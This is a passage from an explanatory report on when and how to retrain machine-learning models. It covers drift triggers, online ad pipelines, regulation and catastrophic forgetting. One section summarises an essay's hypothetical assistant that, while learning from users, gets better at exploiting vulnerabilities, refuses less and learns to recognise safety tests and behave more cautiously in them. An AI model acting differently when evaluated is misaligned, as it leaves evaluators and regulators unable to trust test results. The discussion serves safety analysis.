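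They also prove a limit on how many retrains can be worthwhile. If two models trained one period apart never differ by more than L in error rate, the best plan over T periods uses at most T − √(α/L) retrains. With T = 10, α = 1 and L = 0.02, that allows two. But a single retrain in this example would cost 1 and save at most 0.6, so the team shouldn't retrain at all. Because the limit is this loose, the formula is more useful for ruling out retraining than for choosing a schedule.

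Regol and colleagues decide when to retrain by forecasting the error rates of the current model and of models not yet trained, using a simple regression on past results. Their method retrains when a cautious estimate of the total cost, its 95th percentile, is lower with a new model than without one. They tested it on seven datasets, including electricity prices, flight delays and wildlife photos. Averaged over a range of retraining costs, its total cost was the lowest on six of the seven. An earlier cost-aware method did slightly better on flight delays.

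In the electricity results, how often retraining was worthwhile depended heavily on its cost. A planner with perfect knowledge of future error rates would never have retrained at the high cost (α = 0.9), but would have retrained 5.6 times on average at the low cost (α = 0.1). ADWIN, a standard drift detector, retrained once on average in both cases because it ignores cost. The new method retrained 0.1 times at the high cost and 2.5 times at the low cost, so it adjusted in the right direction but still retrained too rarely at the low cost.

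Dasari compared simpler policies over 3,933 simulated runs, giving each a budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrains. One policy spread its retrains evenly over time. Another retrained when the recent error rate passed a threshold. The third used ADWIN, which compares recent errors with earlier ones and signals when the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The table gives accuracy on synthetic data after the drift began, for models that stayed frozen between retrains.

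| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule did clearly better under abrupt and gradual drift. The triggers did better when the data kept switching between two states, but that difference could have been due to chance. The schedule also had the best average accuracy on the two real datasets, which covered network intrusions and loan defaults.

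The triggers failed for opposite reasons. The error threshold used 66 to 77% of its budget before the drift began, while ADWIN detected gradual drift so rarely that it used only 30% of its budget. Slow deployment raised the error threshold's accuracy after abrupt drift from 49.3% to 71.7%, because updates in progress blocked false alarms and left some of the budget for later.

Part of this failure comes from how the threshold was set. The normal error rate was 23.8%, and the alarm went off when the rate over the latest 200 predictions reached 27%. In a sample that small, chance alone moves the error rate by about 3 points, so false alarms were bound to be common. Dasari tuned the settings on a few simulated streams and found that the same threshold behaved very differently on others. A better-designed trigger might have done well, but a team with little data for tuning could easily make the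 same mistake.

Katz got the opposite result with a better measurement. A second copy of the model, the shadow, keeps learning from new data while the deployed copy stays frozen. The gap between them is the "learning debt". Katz measures it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

debt = D_KL(shadow ‖ deployed)

This gap widens even when nothing in the world changes, because the shadow model keeps refining its estimates. Katz therefore subtracts the gap that is normal for a deployed model of the same age and retrains when the remainder exceeds a tuned threshold.

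The test used simulated data and a simple regression model in 72 settings with different kinds of drift, drift rates and retraining costs. The debt trigger had a lower total cost than a tuned calendar in all 72, by 32% on average. It also had a lower total cost than CUSUM, an older method that adds up small losses until they pass a limit, in 58 settings, but the average saving was only 2.5%. A more elaborate version, which estimated the cost of waiting and compared it with the cost of retraining, did better than CUSUM in only 6. Most of the gain therefore came from replacing the calendar with a good trigger, and the choice of trigger mattered less.

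The calendar schedule may have been a weak baseline. In simulations with no drift, it retrained about 47 times over 200 periods and had a cost of 2.77 units, compared with 0.88 for never retraining. A schedule with a long enough interval would have matched the 0.88.

Still, differences in design plausibly explain why Katz's results differ from Dasari's. Dasari's triggers reacted to raw errors, which also rise by chance or when examples become harder. Katz's trigger compared the deployed model with a fresher shadow model, which comes much closer to measuring an update's benefit. Katz also penalized each retrain instead of capping the number, so a false alarm never used up the last chance to respond, and new versions took effect one period later. The shadow is itself an online learner. A team that runs one already trains continuously, so its main reason not to serve the shadow directly is the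 cost of changing the deployed version.

Katz, who works at Airbnb, also describes a model of how far ahead guests book, which the company retrained every six months. On January 26, 2024, a change in payment policy shifted bookings toward nearer dates. The debt trigger would have retrained the model on March 8, 16 weeks before the next scheduled date. It would also have retrained the model once in 2023 without any visible shock. By Katz's accounting, the trigger cost about a third as much as the schedule over two years. This is one event in private data, but it favors a trigger because the change was rare, sudden and lasting, and the next scheduled update was far off.

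A fixed schedule does about as well as triggered retraining, or better, when drift is steady, when outcomes arrive late, or when errors are too noisy to separate a real change from chance. But teams don't always know in advance when to expect drift. *Modyn* (2023), which describes a system for managing training on growing datasets, tested triggers on school yearbook photographs. Its drift detectors handled the period of strongest change without prior knowledge of the dataset, whereas engineers had to choose the schedules from experience. Dasari suggests combining the two by retraining on a slow schedule and adding a trigger for large shocks, but did not test this design.

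## What must be built and tested before a model can update itself?

As the cost formula showed, updating a model every few minutes is worthwhile only if each release costs almost nothing. To get the cost that low, a company has to automate the work people do between scheduled versions: collecting outcomes, checking data, testing new weights and undoing bad updates.

### From a prediction to a weight update

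Suppose a user searches for "yarn for sale" at noon. The model predicts a 15.3% chance that the user will click a shop's ad, and the ad appears. The serving system logs the model's inputs with an ID for the request.

The system has to save the inputs as they were when the model made its prediction. Suppose one input is the number of yarn ads the user has clicked today. If a program recalculates this number in the evening, the count will include the click that the model was supposed to predict. A model trained on such data would look accurate in training but do badly in production, where the answer isn't available in advance.

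Forty seconds later the user clicks, and a different log records it. A program called a joiner has to match the click with the saved inputs. A 2014 Facebook paper describes one that keeps recent ad views in a queue, with an index of their request IDs. When a click arrives, the joiner looks up the ID and marks that view as clicked. When a view's time in the queue ends, the joiner sends it to the training program as a finished example, clicked or not. ByteDance's Monolith works similarly but also moves older views to disk, because users sometimes buy a product days after seeing it.

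Software then checks the example for missing or impossible values, the training program updates the weights, and the system copies the changed weights to the machines that serve users. Scheduled training needs most of these steps too, but an error in a nightly job usually delays the next version or spoils one that nobody is using yet. When a model learns online, the same error can reach users within minutes.

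### Waiting for a click

Users never report that they aren't going to click on an ad, so a joiner can only wait for a while and then assume that no click is coming. The table shows the effect of different waiting times on the yarn ad, whose true click rate is 15.3%. It assumes that 80% of clicks arrive within a minute, 95% within ten minutes and 99% within an hour.

| Waiting time | Clicks captured | Click rate in the training data |
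|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 80% | 12.2% |
| 10 minutes | 95% | 14.5% |
| 1 hour | 99% | 15.1% |

If the joiner waits only briefly for a click, it labels many ad views as non-clicks before their clicks arrive, and the model learns a click rate that is too low. Waiting an hour makes the labels nearly right, but the model then learns from every example an hour late, and the joiner has to store an hour of ad views. Facebook's engineers found that they could reduce the error in the click rate to a fraction of a percent with a manageable amount of memory.

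Twitter's ad system didn't wait to update. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) reports that delaying updates by even five minutes could be "very damaging", because new campaigns and special events change click rates quickly, but it gives no figures for the damage. In Monolith's simulation, updating more often than hourly brought little benefit, so the harm from waiting probably differs a lot between systems.

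Twitter trained on every ad view immediately, with the label "no click". If the user clicked later, the system trained on the same view again, this time with the label "click". Suppose 1,000 users see the yarn ad and 153 of them click. The model then trains on 1,000 non-clicks and 153 clicks, so the click rate in its data is 153/1,153, or 13.3%. In general, if the true rate is p, the model learns

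b = p / (1 + p)

Ktena and colleagues tested two corrections based on this formula. The first leaves training unchanged and converts the model's output b to p = b/(1 − b), which turns 13.3% back into 15.3%. The second reweights the training examples, multiplying the loss on each click by 1 + p and the loss on each non-click by (1 − p)(1 + p). Because p is unknown, it uses the model's current prediction instead. At p = 0.153, the 153 clicks count as 176.4 and the 1,000 non-clicks as 976.6, so clicks make up 15.3% of the weighted total.

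Both corrections improved the model in a week-long experiment on live traffic. Compared with always predicting the average click rate, the model's loss was 7.7% lower without a correction and 13.4% lower with either one. Revenue per thousand ad requests rose by 54 to 55%. The experiment did not apply advertisers' budget limits, so the revenue gain would probably be smaller in normal service, where campaigns stop when their money runs out. Twitter (2019) later used the second correction throughout its ad system.

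Neither correction changes the order in which labels arrive. A new ad's first thousand views all enter training as non-clicks, and its clicks follow over the next minutes and hours. The ad's predicted click rate can therefore dip at first and recover later. This is a problem because new ads are one of the main reasons to learn online. Ktena and colleagues acknowledge it and suggest making the correction depend on how much time has passed.

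### When the click stream breaks

Sometimes every label goes wrong at once. If a fault stops click events from reaching the joiner while ad views keep arriving, the joiner labels every view "no click". At the earlier example's learning rate of 0.1, about 24 of these views would halve the yarn ad's predicted click rate, and about 320 would bring it down to 1%. Real systems use lower learning rates, but they process thousands of examples a second.

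Facebook's engineers warned that this could reduce the number of ads the system shows, because an ad's expected value depends on its predicted click rate. They suggested automatically disconnecting the training program from the joiner whenever the training data change abruptly. The system then keeps running with its current weights until someone fixes the fault. The model gets slightly more out of date every hour, but that usually does much less harm than training on data that wrongly show nobody clicking.

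If a system stops recording clicks entirely, the fault is easy to detect. When users view 100,000 ads a minute and click on 2% of them, the system should record about 2,000 clicks a minute, and chance typically moves that count by about 44. A fault that loses only 5% of clicks lowers the count by about 100. An alarm set to go off at 1,900 clicks a minute would also go off by chance about 17 times a day. Averaging over an hour almost eliminates these false alarms, but the model may train on bad labels for most of that hour. The alarm also has to allow for normal changes in click rates between morning and night.

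Faults that affect a small group of users are harder to notice. If a new version of a phone app stops reporting clicks, the overall click rate may barely move while the model learns that people with that version never click. Breaking down accuracy by group, as Google does, would help reveal such faults if the breakdown includes the affected group.

Automatic disconnection can also stop the model from learning when learning is most valuable. On the first morning of a big sale, for example, click rates really do change abruptly, and this may trigger the alarm. Engineers can make the alarm less sensitive before events they expect, but online learning is supposed to handle unexpected events too.

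### Checking and restoring a finished version

A scheduled training run produces fixed weights, so the team can run the old and new versions on the same examples, compare their results for different groups of users, and investigate any predictions that changed a lot. It can then run the new version in the background without showing anyone its predictions, or release it to a small share of users first. Engineers in the Berkeley interviews described releasing models in stages like these. Because the old version still exists, the servers can quickly switch back to it if something goes wrong.

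A live learner can save checkpoints too, as Google's does at the end of each training period. But restoring a checkpoint discards everything the model has learned since. To recover what it learned from good data, the team has to remove or relabel the faulty examples in the log and train on that period again. This is manageable if somebody notices the fault within a day. If the fault began two months ago, the last clean checkpoint is two months old, and the team may no longer have all the data it needs to retrain from there.

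A company can also put an automatic release gate between the live learner and its users. Twitter's training process produced a new model every ten minutes, which is enough time for a program to compare each one with its predecessor on recent data. This check can catch a model that has crashed or whose predictions have suddenly become absurd. It is much less useful for detecting small losses of accuracy, because the most recent examples don't yet have reliable labels. Twitter waited nine hours to get clean labels for its evaluations, and the training process produced another 54 models in that time.

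### Can a company test a model that keeps changing?

Accuracy on recorded data doesn't always predict how users will respond, so companies also run trials in which they randomly assign users to the old model or the new one. The number of users needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

where p is the current click rate and δ is the change that the trial should be able to detect. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which is about 15.7. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The formula assumes that each user sees one ad.

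At a click rate of 2%, a relative change of 1% moves the rate to 2.02%, so δ = 0.0002. Each group then needs 16 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.0002², or about 7.8 million users.

| Relative change in click rate | Users per group |
|---|---|
| 20% | 20,000 |
| 5% | 314,000 |
| 1% | 7.8 million |
| 0.1% | 784 million |

If a model changes every hour, a trial that can detect a 1% difference in each version would need almost 16 million users an hour. A few companies might have that many, but two versions trained an hour apart probably differ by much less than 1%, and detecting a 0.1% difference would take more than 1.5 billion users. Even with enough users, the company would have to wait for their clicks, and by then a newer version would have replaced the one in the trial. Short trials can still catch severe failures, since 40,000 users are enough to detect a 20% drop.

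Instead of testing each version, a company can test the updating procedure, meaning the learning rule, data checks and release schedule together. It splits users into two groups for several weeks and gives each group a model that keeps learning under a different procedure. The weights change throughout, but the trial shows which procedure does better on average. Twitter ran this kind of experiment with models that all trained continuously and differed only in how they handled delayed clicks.

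I expect a procedure that passes such a trial to keep working under similar conditions, but a short trial can miss instability that develops slowly.

Ktena and colleagues tested a third way of handling delayed clicks, which is meant to reverse the effect of the earlier "no click" update whenever a click arrives. On recorded data, it was almost exactly as accurate as the best method. In live service, it at first earned 37% more revenue than the uncorrected model, but its training became unstable and broke down within two days, a failure that a one-day trial would have missed.

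The trial was also too small to show what happens when a new model chooses most of the ads it learns from. Each of Twitter's experimental models served only 1% of traffic, so nearly all of its training data came from ads that the existing model had chosen. A company therefore still needs alarms and checkpoints after it tests its procedure.

### Rules on models that change after approval

Regulators of medical devices have adopted a version of the same idea. In the United States, a manufacturer usually needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets the agency approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device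 should contain:

- a list of specific planned changes
- the methods for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing updates
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

A manufacturer that follows its approved plan doesn't have to apply again for each change, but departing from the plan can make the device illegal to sell. The current edition of the FDA's guidance, issued in August 2025, keeps this three-part structure. The guidance is not binding.

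A plan can include updates that software makes automatically, even in a device that adapts continuously during use. The FDA will consider such plans but notes that they are more complex, and it suggests that manufacturers limit what automatic updates can change. It also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the previous version. If a manufacturer compared only with the previous version and accepted a loss of up to half a percentage point of accuracy each time, the device could be five points less accurate than the original after ten updates without ever failing a test. If an update fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the problem, it should record the failure and not release the update.

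The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) takes a similar approach to systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must show that these systems meet the act's requirements, often through an internal assessment. Under Article 43, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. But if a system continues to learn after its sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of biased feedback loops.

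These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus kept the exception for planned changes.

It is still unclear how much a provider can plan in advance. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels research center whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of an employer that periodically retrains a hiring model on the latest twelve months of applications. The data are the same kind as before, but the model's accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups. Whether that is a substantial modification depends partly on what the first assessment covered.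 Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly, although doing so means more work at the start.

Another of CERRE's examples shows why approving each model separately may not be enough. A hospital uses one model to estimate patients' risk before surgery, and a second model uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm after surgery. The first model's provider releases a planned update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The scores no longer mean what they did when the second model's provider tested with them, so the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the second model. With continuous updates, this could happen gradually, and neither provider would have a particular release to investigate.

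US bank regulators give more general advice. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies, replaced guidance from 2011. It says banks should generally validate a model, which means assessing its reliability and limitations, before first using it. How often they repeat this should depend partly on how often and how much the model changes. The guidance also recommends review by experts who are independent enough to object and influential enough to get changes made. People can't review a new version every ten minutes, so a bank with a live learner would have to validate the updating procedure and monitor the results.

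The guidance isn't enforceable on its own, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to request information about how banks use those systems.

None of these rules prohibits online learning, but they make it more expensive because a company has to specify and justify its automatic updates in advance. Most advertising and shopping models fall outside the rules, so the rules can't explain why periodic retraining is common there too. Even without the rules, hospitals and banks would often have little reason to update a model every hour, because the outcomes it predicts take a long time to become known.

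### Safety evaluations of frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, test them for dangerous abilities before release. For example, experts may spend days trying to get a model to help develop a biological weapon. Government institutes also run such tests, and bills pending in the US Congress could make some of them mandatory. The results apply directly to the released model only if its weights stay the same.

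The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that learning from users would undermine this process. The argument applies to changes to a model's weights, not to features that save notes about a user and add them to the model's input. A developer can delete a saved note that causes trouble, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

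The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. Security researchers discuss software vulnerabilities with it, so it gets better at exploiting them. Other users object, often for legitimate reasons, when it refuses a request, and it gradually learns to refuse less. It may also learn to recognize safety tests by their style and behave more cautiously in them than with ordinary users. In each case, the original test results no longer describe the assistant that people are using.

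These examples are hypothetical, and the essay doesn't estimate how quickly such changes would happen. Models with fixed weights can also learn to recognize tests during their original training. But the essay is right that a test of one set of weights is weaker evidence about a different set, and that the evidence gets weaker as the weights move further away. Test results for the ad models can go out of date quickly, since a broken click stream can ruin a model that was accurate an hour earlier.

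Developers could repeat the tests automatically. To be 95% confident that a model gives in to fewer than one in 1,000 harmful requests of a certain kind, a developer would need to run about 3,000 test requests without a failure, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. Repeating that every hour would take 72,000 requests a day, a small number for a large AI company. But the result would cover only requests similar to those tested. Experts find new weaknesses by trying one approach, studying the response and adapting, which takes much longer.

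Another problem, raised by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is that a model might learn from the tests themselves and get better at passing them. A developer can keep its own tests out of the training data, but this would be harder with outside testers who pose as ordinary users, since the developer wouldn't know which conversations to exclude.

The essay suggests requiring a new evaluation when a model has moved a certain distance from the version that evaluators tested. A developer might calculate that distance with a measure like Katz's learning debt, which measures how far two models' predictions differ. But an average over ordinary conversations would hardly change if the model became dangerous only on questions about pathogens, so the developer would have to include those questions deliberately. The essay also suggests logging what the model learns, giving regulators continuous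 access, or keeping the parts of the model responsible for safe behavior fixed while other parts learn. The last option requires knowing which parts those are, and changes elsewhere in the network could still alter their effect.

Another proposal is to check after each update whether the model's internal mechanisms for refusing requests are still intact. This might catch a problem before it shows up in the model's answers, and could be faster than testing thousands of requests. According to the essay, the necessary tools don't exist yet, because most current methods for studying a network's internal workings assume fixed weights.

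Approving planned changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices, would also be harder for a general-purpose assistant. A device has a defined use, so its manufacturer can list the planned changes and set a required level of accuracy. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no initial assessment for a defined purpose, so regulators lack a clear baseline for judging later changes.

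A developer could avoid most of these problems by letting a private copy of the model learn continuously and releasing a checkpoint only after a full evaluation. Users would still get periodic updates. If the evaluation took three weeks, every version would be at least three weeks out of date on release, no matter how quickly the private copy learned.

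## Why do neural networks forget when they train only on new data?

A developer that lets a private copy of a model learn continuously has to check what the copy has forgotten as well as what it has learned. Many weights in a neural network affect several tasks, so an update that improves performance on one task can reduce it on another. If the training data cover only the new task, the loss doesn't include that damage, so nothing steers gradient descent away from it. A model with two weights is enough to show this.

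### Two weights and two tasks

Suppose a model with weights w₁ and w₂ has to do two tasks, with losses

L_A = (w₁ − 1)² and L_B = (w₁ + w₂)²

Task A is solved when w₁ = 1, whatever the value of w₂. Task B is solved when the two weights sum to 0. After the model learns A, its weights are (1, 0), which give a loss of 0 on A and 1 on B.

Now the team trains the model on B alone. B's gradient is 2(w₁ + w₂) for both weights, so each step lowers them by the same amount until they sum to zero at (0.5, −0.5). B's loss is now 0, but A's has risen to 0.25. Both losses are zero at (1, −1), so the model could have fit B without getting worse at A. But B's loss is zero wherever the weights sum to zero, and gradient descent stops at the nearest such point.

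Training on both tasks together minimizes L_A + L_B, which is zero only at (1, −1). As soon as w₁ drops below 1, the gradient from A's data pushes it back up, and w₂ makes the rest of the change needed to fit B. Retraining on accumulated data works the same way.

Alternating between the tasks also works if the model keeps returning to each one. Another round of A moves the weights from (0.5, −0.5) to (1, −0.5), and another round of B moves them to (0.75, −0.75). A's loss is then 0.0625, a quarter of what it was after the first round of B, and each further cycle divides it by four. So a model is much less likely to forget a task that keeps returning than one that disappears from the data.

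A model should forget old answers that are no longer correct. If the correct value of w₁ changes from 1 to 2, training on equal amounts of old and new data ends at 1.5, which is wrong for both periods. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) calls such a change real drift. In virtual drift, new kinds of input appear but the old answers stay correct. Replay, which mixes stored old examples into later training, suits virtual drift but can keep a model from adapting to real drift.

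Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen identified and named the problem in 1989. Their small network learned to add one to single digits, then lost that ability when they trained it to add two. Modern networks also forget this way. Cossu and colleagues describe a standard test in which a network learns to recognize handwritten 0s and 1s, then 2s and 3s, and so on up to 9. With plain training on each pair in turn, accuracy on the earlier digits drops to almost zero because the network predicts only the latest pair. The network usually forgets less if it only has to label each digit as odd or even, since the possible answers stay the same.

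### Replaying old data

In the two-weight model, replay needs very little old data. If A's loss counts a tenth as much as B's, the best point is still (1, −1), but training takes longer to reach it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the remaining error in w₁ eventually halves about every 70 steps, compared with every 9 when the tasks count equally. Real networks may not have a point that is perfect for every task, so the amount of replay can also affect the final result.

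*Transfer Learning and Experience Replay for Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) measured how the benefit of replay grows with the amount of old data replayed. It adapted a model that predicts airflow around cars to a new set of designs. Replaying 10% of the old training cases reduced errors on the original kind of design by 16 to 21%, compared with no replay. Replaying half of them reduced errors by 30 to 35%, and replaying all of them by 36 to 42%. Choosing a more varied sample instead of a random one helped by only a percentage point or two.

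A network that trains on stored old examples can still forget once those examples are deleted. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), software agents trained on four driving tasks in sequence for 500,000 steps each, starting with perpendicular parking. The SAC algorithm trained from a buffer of its last million steps, so it kept the parking examples until step one million. SAC retained its earlier skills while enough old examples remained, whereas the PPO algorithm showed signs of forgetting after the task changed.

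*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Free Federated Continual Forecasting via Two-Tier Replay* (2026) avoids this loss by keeping a permanent store of old examples and a separate store of recent ones. In its forecasting tests, the two stores did better than a single store in which new examples gradually replaced old ones. Compared with a frozen model, training on new data alone improved temperature forecasts but made wind-speed forecasts worse.

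Forgetting can also build up too slowly for a short test to detect. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) put a model through thirteen warm-start updates, with different amounts of replay, and compared the results with those of a model trained from scratch.

| Practice | Score after the thirteenth update |
|---|---|
| Never update | 0.350 |
| Warm start, no replay | 0.375 |
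| Warm start, half replay | 0.518 |
| Warm start, full replay | 0.525 |
| Retrain from scratch | 0.464 |

After thirteen updates without replay, the model was not measurably better than one that had never been updated. Through the fourth update, though, the results without replay were indistinguishable from those with full replay. A team that tested only the first few updates could have concluded that it didn't need old data.

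The researchers attribute the loss to the accumulated updates rather than the warm start, because the model without replay also did much worse than a newly trained one that began from the same initial weights. The advantage of full replay over retraining from scratch was small enough to be due to chance.

Replay adds computation, though. An update with full replay used about 6% more computation than retraining from scratch. Half replay used about half as much as retraining and scored almost the same as full replay. For an online learner, replaying one old example with every new one would roughly double the training computation.

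### Protecting old weights and adding new ones

Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2016, protects old abilities without storing old examples. It adds a penalty for changing weights that matter to the old task:

L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i after training on the old task. Fᵢ, the Fisher information for that weight, measures how sensitive the model's predictions on the old task are to changes in it. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

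In the two-weight example, the penalty works perfectly. A's loss doesn't depend on w₂, so F₂ is zero and w₂ can move freely. The penalty on w₁ is a multiple of A's loss, (w₁ − 1)², so training on B with the penalty ends at (1, −1).

If the model learns the tasks in the opposite order, the method fails. Suppose it first solves B at (0, 0) and then trains on A. B is equally sensitive to both weights, so with λ = 1 and Fᵢ equal to the curvature of B's loss (2 for each weight), the model minimizes

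(w₁ − 1)² + w₁² + w₂²

The result is (0.5, 0), where both tasks have a loss of 0.25. The solution at (1, −1) still exists, but reaching it requires the two weights to move in opposite directions. The penalty treats them separately, so it doesn't account for a fall in w₂ making up for a rise in w₁. A stronger penalty would lower B's loss but raise A's.

Large networks have many such interactions between weights. According to *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*, penalty methods tend to fail when new categories keep arriving and the model has to choose among all of them. Replay usually works better in those cases.

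Another remedy is to give each new task its own weights. The team could freeze the two-weight model at (1, 0), add a weight w₃ that only task B uses, and change B's loss to (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)². Training then sets w₃ to −1 and doesn't affect A. But the model grows with every task, and the system has to determine which weights each request needs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for machines such as robots, adds that frozen parts can't improve from further training. The model therefore can't get better at A, even if a later task's data would help.

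### When a network loses its ability to learn

After training for a long time, a network can also become worse at learning anything new. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It is separate from forgetting, and a network can have either problem without the other.

One cause is units that stop responding. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If an update makes a unit's input negative for every example, its output and gradient are always zero, so further training doesn't change its incoming weights. If this happens to many units, the network has less capacity for new tasks.

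In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues measured the decline by training a network on a long sequence of tasks built from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. In each task, the network had to learn to distinguish two kinds of object, and the researchers tested it on new photographs of them. Accuracy fell from about 89% on an early task to about 77% on the 2,000th, roughly what a simple linear model achieves. Forgetting can't explain this drop, because each test covered only the task the network had just learned.

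Their remedy, continual backpropagation, repeatedly resets a small fraction of the least-used units to random values. Ash and Adams found a similar fix for warm-started networks, shrinking the old weights and adding noise.

Training from scratch avoids the problem because every version starts with fresh weights. Companies that train models online may also avoid most of it, since they replace a model whenever they adopt a new design. Google's streaming ad models show that a network can learn from a stream in commercial use, but not that one set of weights could keep learning indefinitely.

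### What language models lose in fine-tuning

Developers usually adapt a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers written by people or other models. How much it forgets depends partly on how it learned its earlier skills.

*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) compared two models that had learned to solve the same reasoning problems from different written solutions. One copied solutions from an earlier training run of a language model, and the other copied the steps of a conventional solver program. They solved 61.2% and 58.9% of the problems, respectively. After twenty more updates on examples that contained only final answers, the first model solved 2.6% and the second solved 40.6%. The initial scores did not predict that the first model would be so much more fragile.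 The training differed in several ways, and the researchers didn't isolate which one mattered.

Restricting each update doesn't guarantee that a model will keep old answers either. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) adjusted each of 8,192 updates to satisfy a mathematical constraint. Every update met the constraint within the allowed error, yet one model kept only about 4% of the answers it had learned. In a separate test with computer code, replay raised the share of old answers kept by 70 percentage points compared with plain fine-tuning, with an uncertainty range of 56 to 85 points.

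Average scores can hide some of these losses. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updates to self-driving software, therefore compares each update with the original version and counts the individual cases that got worse. A general assistant has far more tasks than any benchmark covers, so its developer could still miss the loss of a skill that nobody tested.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

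In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Two groups have found that language models forget less when trained this way than with supervised fine-tuning.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 8 billion weights to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles. They measured the gain on the trained task and the average drop on other tasks, including mathematics and refusing harmful requests. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the trained task without a noticeable drop on the others. Supervised fine-tuning could achieve similar or larger gains, but with much more forgetting. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then learned the new task less well,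 even with more training.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found the same pattern when they trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, and when they trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best results of each method, so the difference isn't just due to one badly chosen learning rate.

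Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model's behavior less. They measure the change on the new task with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model π₀ and the fine-tuned model π:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) × log(π₀(y)/π(y))

The sum covers all possible answers y, and the researchers average it over the new task's questions.

Suppose a model answers a question with a short correct answer 50% of the time, a long correct answer 10% of the time, and a wrong answer 40% of the time. Reinforcement learning that only removes the wrong answers leaves 83% short answers and 17% long ones. Supervised fine-tuning only on long correct answers would move the model towards 100% long answers. Both models would always be correct, but the second would have changed its behavior far more. The KL divergence between the new model π and the original model π₀, KL(π ‖ π₀), is 0.51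 for the first and 2.30 for the second.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a standard form of reinforcement learning reaches the fully correct model with the smallest KL(π ‖ π₀). In a small experiment on images, however, KL(π₀ ‖ π) predicted forgetting slightly better. It explained 96% of the variation, compared with 93% for KL(π ‖ π₀) and 34 to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models, it explained 71%.

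The image experiment also tested whether reinforcement learning has some other advantage. A network trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing had to learn to tell odd digits from even ones, and any digit of the right kind counted as a correct answer. The researchers worked out which correct labels would change the network's behavior least and used them for supervised training. The network forgot less about clothing this way than it did with reinforcement learning. So supervised training can preserve old skills if its examples are close to what the model already does.

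Chen and colleagues also conclude that training on the model's own current answers is the key to reducing forgetting. Supervised training on correct answers from the original model wasn't enough, but generating new answers before each pass through the training data greatly reduced forgetting. This takes less compute than generating them at every step.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers a related explanation. Supervised examples have a style as well as a correct answer, and learning the style can disturb earlier predictions. This explanation fits the example of short and long answers, but the paper proves it only for a one-layer model that produces a single word.

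*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found negligible loss of instruction-following in several models after reinforcement learning. But Chen and colleagues cite earlier reports that models lost abilities when developers used reinforcement learning to align them with human preferences. They also built a simplified case in which the model could represent only one cluster of answers. There, reinforcement learning forgot more, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old task, compared with 0.64 for supervised training. With two clusters, supervised training lost 0.12 and reinforcement learning kept the old cluster largely intact. They argue that real language models are more like the two-cluster case.

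A model can also forget parts of the task it is currently learning. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked individual problems during reinforcement learning and found that the model learned to solve some and later failed them again. Replaying the model's earlier successful answers helped it keep solving those problems. Average accuracy can rise throughout a run despite this forgetting if the model learns to solve more problems than it forgets.

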